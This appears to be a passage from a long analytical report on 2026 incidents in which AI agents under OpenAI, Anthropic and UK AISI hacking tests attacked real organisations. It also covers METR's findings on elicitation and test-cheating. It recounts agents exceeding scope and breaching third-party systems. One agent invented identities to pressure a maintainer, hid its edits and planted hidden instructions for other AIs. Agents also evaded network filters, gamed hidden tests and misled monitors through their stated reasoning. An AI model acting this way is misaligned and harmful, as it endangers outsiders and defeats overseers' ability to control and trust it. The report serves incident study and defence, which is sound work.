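OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack. For instance, its filters would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. This is weak evidence because ExploitGym's tasks require attacks, so a filter against hacking should flag the assigned work too. It doesn't show that the filter can distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking Hugging Face, though it does suggest that a customer would have had trouble starting anything similar with the public product.

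OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model compromises systems outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a product's harness and system prompt. OpenAI calls the product ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. A large reduction is plausible, since a few written rules had a strong effect in Siren. But even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough with this many agents. One hundredth of 700 is seven, and a single agent found the credentials that let the others into Hugging Face.

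In tests on recordings of the incident, the automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. As with Anthropic's auto mode, a recording can't show what an agent would have tried after being blocked. OpenAI also says its monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that too is a judgement in hindsight. During its review of the incident, OpenAI had used what it learned to improve its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour.

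Someone also has to act on an alert. The alert of 27 June worked, and the responders correctly identified its source, but the run continued. Wijk and colleagues did not assess any of OpenAI's claims about safeguards, because the agreed scope excluded them.

OpenAI's argument is therefore more convincing for its public products than for its evaluations, where the attack happened. Filters that block hacking have to be turned off during a test of hacking ability, but monitoring can stay on because it can check for actions against the wrong target without interfering with the assigned attack. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents in this way, but not these evaluations.

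### What the investigators could and couldn't check

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and agreed on seven questions with them. It could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack.

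The investigators also could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators checked samples of its work and found errors, and they noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Figures such as the 700 attackers depend on its classifications and are best read as estimates.

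Access made a large difference to what the investigators learned. During the second visit, their transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. The final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board, and they discovered that agents had successfully altered records only once they had this set. The published account would have missed this if the investigation had ended after the planned two days.

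Critics objected that the team was too small and the questions too narrow. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Some critics refused to call it independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and would decide whether to invite the same people again. One wanted outside investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom as air-accident investigators.

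The published report is unflattering to OpenAI, so there is little sign that the right to redact biased it in the company's favour. The restrictions on what the investigators could ask are a more serious problem, because they leave OpenAI as the only source on how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's fixes are adequate.

### The repairs, and another failure in September

OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes, disabled ExploitGym and shut down the research model. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, and is developing automated attacks to test those barriers regularly. It also monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On 27 June, the default had been to let the run continue. For the most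 serious alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards agents for recognizing a broken task and stopping, and is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems.

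On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published these plans, another agent evaded a network filter during a training run and queried an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

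The September escape shows that agents could still find gaps in the network limits around OpenAI's training runs after the company had made closing such gaps a priority. It doesn't by itself show that the new controls failed, because OpenAI had said in August that some workloads still needed upgrades. OpenAI responded much more cautiously than in June, when it let the run continue after finding agents using the package service to get around their limits.

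## Test runs connected to the internet: Anthropic's audit and the UK institute's runs

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Within a day, it found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations during hacking tests. On 25 July, AISI started hacking tests with live internet access, and by 28 July an agent had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. None of these agents had to break out of a sandbox, because the internet connection was already open, by mistake in Anthropic's tests and on purpose in AISI's.

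### What Anthropic found in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of these runs involved a break-in, four of them at the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents. All three happened in an environment run by Irregular, an outside company that builds hacking tests for AI developers.

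Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and a flag to retrieve from another machine. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The models had their normal safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring used in Anthropic's products.

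Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes every run that could have reached the internet, whether or not the model had any reason to try, so this figure is not a rate of misconduct.

The first search also missed some runs. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs connected to the internet, including a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work. An automatic first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

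### What each model concluded

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model concluded | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | The company was real but part of the exercise | It lost access to the company's system |
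| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a route to the flag that led through a real public software registry | The internet around it was simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | The internet was a replica, until it recognized a real company | It stopped |

Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions on its assigned target before it found the real company. In its reasoning, it described the site and its users as real, but it then downloaded user records and deleted an account. Anthropic later paused copies of this run at various points and questioned the model. In 89% of its answers the model agreed that the company was real, and in 75% it claimed to have authorization. When the researchers asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that it had none.

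Mythos 5 went further and planned a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. It needed an account on the public registry to publish its package, and it spent most of the session trying to get one, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the hour or so it was available. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

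Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the machines was 2026. When the scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters.

The internal research model investigated more carefully, writing about 50,000 tokens of reasoning on whether the internet was real. It concluded that the internet was a replica and broke into neighbouring machines that it took for other contestants' targets. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

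In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its most recent model had stopped without prompting. Later replays from the same point weakened the case for optimism, as the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

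Anthropic is least worried about the early version of Opus 4.6. It recognized that its task had become impossible and tried to give up eight times. But it took over a stranger's machine and read one person's private information, and in only about 1% of its reasoning did it consider that the machine might not be part of the exercise.

### A false prompt and a reckless model

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. There is a good case for this, because the testers had asked for an attack, told the models that nothing around them was real and left the machines online. Such exercises normally include realistic details, so a realistic target would not by itself show that something was wrong.

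OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models made the same mistake. In an Irregular test that was also meant to be offline, the model attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. It got in through a basic weakness, then found and used login details for the site. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. Because the mistake appears across developers, it is harder to attribute to the way Anthropic trained Claude.

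The later assessment is much more critical of the models. Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements. It identifies two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it pursues the task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic found evidence of bias in Mythos 5 by showing separate copies of the model each result from the run without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. It was evidently able to recognize signs that the systems were real, but it rarely did so once it had a plan that depended on them not being real.

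A second experiment tested whether Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation was driving the behaviour. The researchers edited the transcript just before the point where the model committed to its plan, to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the edit. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

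Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its reply as private (27% of replies, compared with 13% otherwise). Tools that interpret the model's internal activity gave some hints of unspoken doubt, though Anthropic considers these inconclusive.

All of these replays begin from a transcript in which the model has already misbehaved, and a model tends to continue its earlier behavior. Anthropic also used other models to classify most of the results. For both reasons, the comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the individual percentages.

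The models crossed no enforced limit, because the internet connection was open. They also broke no rule by using it, because the prompt falsely stated that there was no internet access rather than forbidding it. But all four models went out of scope, whatever they believed at the time, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular could authorize an attack on a third party's database.

The false statement affects how much the model is to blame. It does little to excuse Opus 4.7, which knew the company was real and never checked for permission. Mythos 5 appears to have a better excuse, but the replays suggest it would often have continued without one. The research model at least tested its belief, although it too favoured the convenient answer. The testers are responsible for putting all four in a position to do harm, and for giving two of them no working way to quit when their targets disappeared.

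### What would have stopped them

Some of the remedies take little effort. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 attack with a notice on the company's system that prohibited access, the share of replays in which the model accessed the system fell from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A direct message from the operator reduced the share to zero. Evidence that the company was real had made almost no difference, which is consistent with the model having already recognized that the company was real but misjudged its own authorization.

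A reminder of its scope also affected Mythos 5, but the effect soon weakened. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed. The researchers inserted the reminder after the attack was under way, so stating the scope at the start might work better. Still, the result suggests that a single sentence in a prompt is weak protection over a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

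The research model benefited most from a command, added by Anthropic, that let it end an impossible task without penalty. It used the command in every replay, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The reporting tools in Siren worked on a similar principle.

Anthropic also tested its safeguards on the first three incidents. The results were less reassuring than its July claim that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. The filters against hacking would have stopped all three runs almost immediately, but mainly because the prompts described a hacking exercise. OpenAI's evidence about its own filters has the same weakness. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Auto mode's instructions allow intended hacking exercises, and the research model's attack looked like one.

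A separate monitor reads transcripts after a run to look for sabotage and unusual recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model hadn't written down its realization that it was causing harm. Reasoning helps a monitor when the model openly acknowledges what it is doing, but misleads it when the model has reached a mistaken conclusion, so a monitor probably needs to judge the actions both with and without the reasoning.

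In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. It also built monitors that block suspected sandbox escapes as they happen. Anthropic says these monitors would reliably have caught the incidents, though it built them with hindsight.

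METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. It has broader access than OpenAI gave for the Hugging Face investigation, with an initial eight weeks instead of six days on site, transcripts from outside the incident period, and permission for Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

### AISI's runs with the internet switched on

AISI tested the agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for hacking practice. It tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would.

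OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the seven, says the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. The prompt did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The table gives the number of affected runs for each model, calculated from these figures.

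| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belong to one long effort by a single agent running Mythos 5 to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, the people who approve changes to the code, and invented several identities to pressure one of them to accept its change. When somebody publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent real people messages and files, some of them malicious, and planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them.

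The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public, already suspicious, opened it only in an isolated environment made for that purpose, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI admits that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant because there was no technical barrier.

GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. It used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. OpenAI says the server did not work as intended and that there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

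In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done or to work with other agents. In the AISI incident, however, the agent disguised its activity to deceive a person. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used this material. The absence of concealment and cooperation in Anthropic's run was therefore not a general feature of Mythos 5.

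AISI's runs also show that this behaviour can occur without a false prompt from the tester. Mythos 5 again attempted a supply-chain attack in these runs. AISI meant its agents to use the internet, so the belief that they were offline can't explain what they did.

The agents may still have thought they were in a fictional exercise. AISI can't say when, or to what extent, Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes published reasoning in which the model judged that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably real but treated the developers there as part of the test. This combination is strange, and convenient for an agent trying to deceive those developers.

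Tasks that seemed impossible contributed to the overstepping here too. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so fixing the prompt would not have prevented every case.

Commentators emphasized different things. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, described the episode as AISI accidentally attacking other companies. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the agents' conduct "genie behavior". AISI accepts some responsibility because its design and configuration made the behaviour possible.

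### An accidental opening and a deliberate one

Scientific American points out that AISI's agents did not break out of their sandboxes. The virtual machines kept them away from AISI's other systems, as intended, and no agent tried to attack those systems. But a sandbox with an open internet connection protects only the organisation running the test, so everyone else depends on the agent staying within its scope.

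Connecting a test to the internet deliberately should be safer than doing so by accident, because the testers know about the connection and can prepare for it. People who believe that a test is offline have little reason to watch its traffic. AISI discovered its problem much sooner than Anthropic and Irregular, which took months. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the runs began, and ended them all within an hour of the alert. Anthropic and Irregular's January incident came to light in August, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing.

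Yet AISI gave up much of this advantage because it had no monitoring designed for the evaluation. The alert came from a general security check that flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If the agent had not used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the runs might have continued longer.

AISI also had some warning. On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, it published a study of models cheating in its hacking evaluations, where each task has a defined scope, and it had found cheating in all of them. AISI explained that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

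AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding to its cyber ranges the detailed network controls it already used in its other evaluations. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can block actions during a run. In October, AISI published an update on these security changes and the work that remained.

### Moving the attack into a simulation

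The other way to protect outsiders is to simulate them. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version with its hacking filters off completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Astra invented identities in these tests, as Mythos 5 had done on the live internet.

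A simulation keeps the maintainers safe and also lets testers run an attack to its end to see whether it succeeds. On the live internet, a responsible tester would have to step in. Testers can also repeat the same simulated situation many times, give it to every model, and change one detail to see whether it matters. AISI's live runs allowed none of this, and nobody could justify repeating them to get a better estimate.

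A simulated test is less realistic because somebody has to invent the maintainers, their replies and the websites, and a capable model may notice. If the model correctly concludes that nothing is real and then attacks, it hurts nobody, so the attack is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person. A model that suspects a test may also behave better than usual, so the test could either overstate or understate the risk.

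Anthropic had this problem when it rebuilt its own incidents as simulations. In a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors, which was similar to its reasoning in the AISI runs.

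Simulated tests are relevant to safety even when a model thinks nothing in them is real, as long as models can be wrong about that. Mythos 5 and the research model did real damage while calling their surroundings a simulation. However, the simulated results can't be used to estimate how often models cause harm in ordinary work, particularly as Anthropic's scenarios used an automated tester that actively tried to provoke bad behaviour.

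AISI's simulated rates can't be meaningfully compared with its live ones, such as Astra's 29.2% with the 8% of live runs (10 of 122) that had unsanctioned actions. The simulated figure counts completed supply-chain attacks, which no agent carried out in the live runs, while the live figure counts runs with any unsanctioned action on the internet, including registering an account. Astra was not among the models that took unsanctioned actions in July, and Mythos 5, which took most of them, is not part of the comparison between Astra and Sol. Earlier live runs also affected later ones, because agents reused what previous agents had left behind, and some live runs had a faulty prompt.

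GPT-5.6 Sol has both live and simulated results, but even these don't show whether the rates differ between the two settings. None of its 35 live runs included a supply-chain attack like the one Mythos 5 attempted. That result is compatible with any true rate up to about 10%, which includes the simulated rate of 6.3%.

Comparing Astra with Sol inside the simulation is more reasonable, since both faced the same test. Astra's rate is more than four times as high. But completing an attack takes skill as well as inclination, and Astra is much better at hacking, so some of the gap may come from attacks that Sol attempted but failed to finish.

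OpenAI, by contrast, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In OpenAI's own tests, as quoted by Socket, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both findings can be true, because a model may reliably avoid a machine that its instructions rule out and still deceive a software maintainer whom the instructions don't mention. A customer who read only OpenAI's figure would conclude that the problem was solved, although AISI found a situation in which the newer model did worse.

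## GPT-5.6 Sol and weak elicitation: how a score depends on the way a model is tested

In June 2026, a few weeks before copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face, METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete. METR (2026) reports three estimates from the same data: about 11, about 71, and more than 270 hours of expert human work. They differ only in how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

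This is an extreme case of under-elicitation, in which a model scores below its ability because of choices the testers made. Under-elicitation differs from sandbagging, in which the model underperforms on purpose.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model would have a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

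METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then chooses a harness on a small set of practice tasks and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

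*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

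To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and longer ones that it usually fails. If a model rarely fails even the longest tasks, the data hardly constrain *h*, so METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

### Three values for one model

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same simple harness.

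| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these values a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model may have been able to solve the task without cheating but taken a shortcut instead. Counting the run as a success may overstate its ability, because finding the answer to a long programming task may take far less skill than doing the task. This method also gives a value far beyond the range that METR trusts.

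Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about *h*, even though it seems the more neutral choice. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

All three values also depend on how well METR detects cheating, since a cheat that its reviewers miss counts as an honest success. METR says that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester could get a different horizon from the same model by rewriting the instructions.

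METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI supplied for other benchmarks. This judgement is reasonable but less independent than METR's own measurement would have been.

### The runs that testers throw away

METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring programming ability, since an employer wouldn't pay for a program that only fools its tests. But when the question is about confinement, the rule can remove the most relevant evidence. An agent that extracts hidden source code has reached something the testers meant to keep from it, and finding flaws in its surroundings is a large part of escaping a sandbox. Yet the rule gives this run the same score as one in which the agent got stuck and gave up.

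A model that breaks a test's rules may therefore show its ability only in the runs that the testers discard, so a low score on the assigned tasks would be no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't have escaped from a well-built sandbox. This doesn't mean that it could have, because hiding an answer from a programmer is easier than containing an attacker.

Testers could avoid this loss by scoring each run twice, once for the assigned task and once for whether the agent got past a limit. They could then fix the flaw the agent used and run the task again. The second run would show whether the model can do the task honestly, which METR didn't know for its longest tasks.

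METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice tendencies that were more dangerous. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

### The same model in two harnesses

The harness can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so a model must learn the rules by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people take. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

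In the first harness, called Standard, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the second, the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations to make room for more. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% in Standard and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. The run with the better headline score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

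OpenAI had found the likely cause in July, when it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra suggest the same cause.

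ARC Prize keeps both harnesses because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Their scores are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%.

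A developer judging whether a sandbox will contain a model needs the higher score. A multi-step escape depends on keeping track of which routes have failed and why, so a harness that discards this information makes the sandbox look stronger than it is.

### Stopping too early

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on AISI's cyber ranges. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved their performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needed no special skill to get this improvement.

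One of the ranges, a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. The best run in that study reached 22. Newer models have finished the range, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* says that none did so with a budget below 30 million tokens. The first round of SandboxEscapeBench stopped at 2.5 million tokens.

AISI found that the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's narrower hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. If escaping a well-maintained sandbox is a long task, a test with a small budget would underestimate a model's ability to do it.

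An attacker can afford larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10. Testers pay much more in total because they must run many tasks several times each.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes at several different budgets. The cost per success should fall as more runs succeed, then rise when extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. But this method doesn't help when every attempt has failed, which is usually the case when a developer wants to claim that a model can't escape. AISI advises more generally checking whether the success rate is still rising when the test ends. If it is, the score is only a lower bound.

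### Refusals, repeated attempts and further training

Refusals can lower a model's score even when it has the skill to do the task. METR (2024) counts them as "spurious" failures in its elicitation guidelines because a little extra training is likely to remove them. The same category includes waiting for an approval that never comes and giving up with most of the budget left. GPT-5.2 did all three in SandboxEscapeBench, and under METR's guidelines testers should correct for them before relying on its score.

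A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. If its true success rate on Cooling Tower is 30% and the attempts are independent, a tester who made one attempt would see a failure 70% of the time, and a tester who made three would see all of them fail about a third of the time.

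Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected examples, can change what the model can do. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the cheap enhancements they surveyed, which included fine-tuning, improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Mythos Preview is a recent but less precise example. The first version AISI tested failed Cooling Tower, and a newer version solved it. AISI doesn't say what Anthropic changed, so fine-tuning may be only part of the explanation.

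*When does capability elicitation bound risk* explains that fine-tuning a model directly on the dangerous task may teach it a skill it didn't have, while fine-tuning it on other tasks may fail to bring out a skill it did have. Training a model to imitate human demonstrations can also hold it back, because agents often work best in ways that people don't. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants.

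### How to look for the missing ability

Under METR's guidelines, testers should first improve the agent on practice tasks, then examine why it fails the real test. If a failure is spurious, such as a refusal or a crash, they should fix the cause and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea and there is no obvious fix, they should count the failure. Some failures fall between these two kinds. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere. Testers can correct these failures as they would a refusal, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and accept any that remain.

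The guidelines also warn that elicitation may be poor if an agent fails easy tasks or its scores on one task vary wildly. Testers should read every run that fell short of the best score and record what went wrong. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to improve them.

METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. It also acknowledged that wrongly excusing a real failure would make a model look too capable. Asking a second team to try is probably the most valuable step, since it doesn't depend on the first team's opinion of its own work.

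Human baselines help to interpret any failures that remain. Knowing that a model fails tasks that take an expert over eight hours is more useful than knowing that it fails 40% of a benchmark. The times are only approximate, though. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its narrow hacking tasks and has few timings for the longest ones. Its estimate for The Last Ones was 14 hours in one publication and roughly 20 in another.

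No test draws out everything a model can do, so testers can add a safety margin for ability they may have missed. Suppose a company plans to strengthen its containment once a model can do eight-hour hacking tasks, and measures a horizon of two hours with a small token budget. That fourfold margin may be too small, because AISI saw a sevenfold increase from tokens alone, and a better harness might add more. Changing the test can also change the result. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing infrastructure, although the model was the same.

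A margin also goes out of date as people find better ways to use a model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* recommends repeating the tests as harnesses and training methods improve. This works while the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can respond to a bad result, but a developer can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) after publishing them.

The tests also need updating. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but these may soon become easy too. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra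 succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI considers Astra's result a minimum for what that model can do.

### Does testing for the maximum exaggerate the risk?

Results from tests with huge budgets, repeated attempts and no safeguards can be a poor guide to what a system will do in ordinary use. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark time horizons greatly exceed what companies see when they use models for real research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. A manager deciding what to delegate should give more weight to results like these than to the best of ten attempts.

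A claim that a model cannot escape is harder to support, because a single success refutes it. Average performance is a poor guide to the best of thousands of runs. Only one of the agents that OpenAI was testing in July needed to find a way out and share it with the others.

The weak results on real work are also less reassuring about sandboxes than they seem. Much real work is hard for models partly because nobody can quickly tell whether the result is good. An agent that tries a way out of a sandbox usually learns at once whether it worked, and AISI found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work.

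The objection does limit which maximum is relevant. If a company caps every run at 5 million tokens and the cap holds, its agents can't use 100 million on an escape unless they can pass their progress from one run to the next. For misuse by people, *When does capability elicitation bound risk* proposes comparing how many testers there are, and how skilled they are, with the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time testers may well find more than a lone attacker would, but no team can match everyone who might work on a model once its weights are public.

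## Sandbagging: can testers tell when a model underperforms on purpose?

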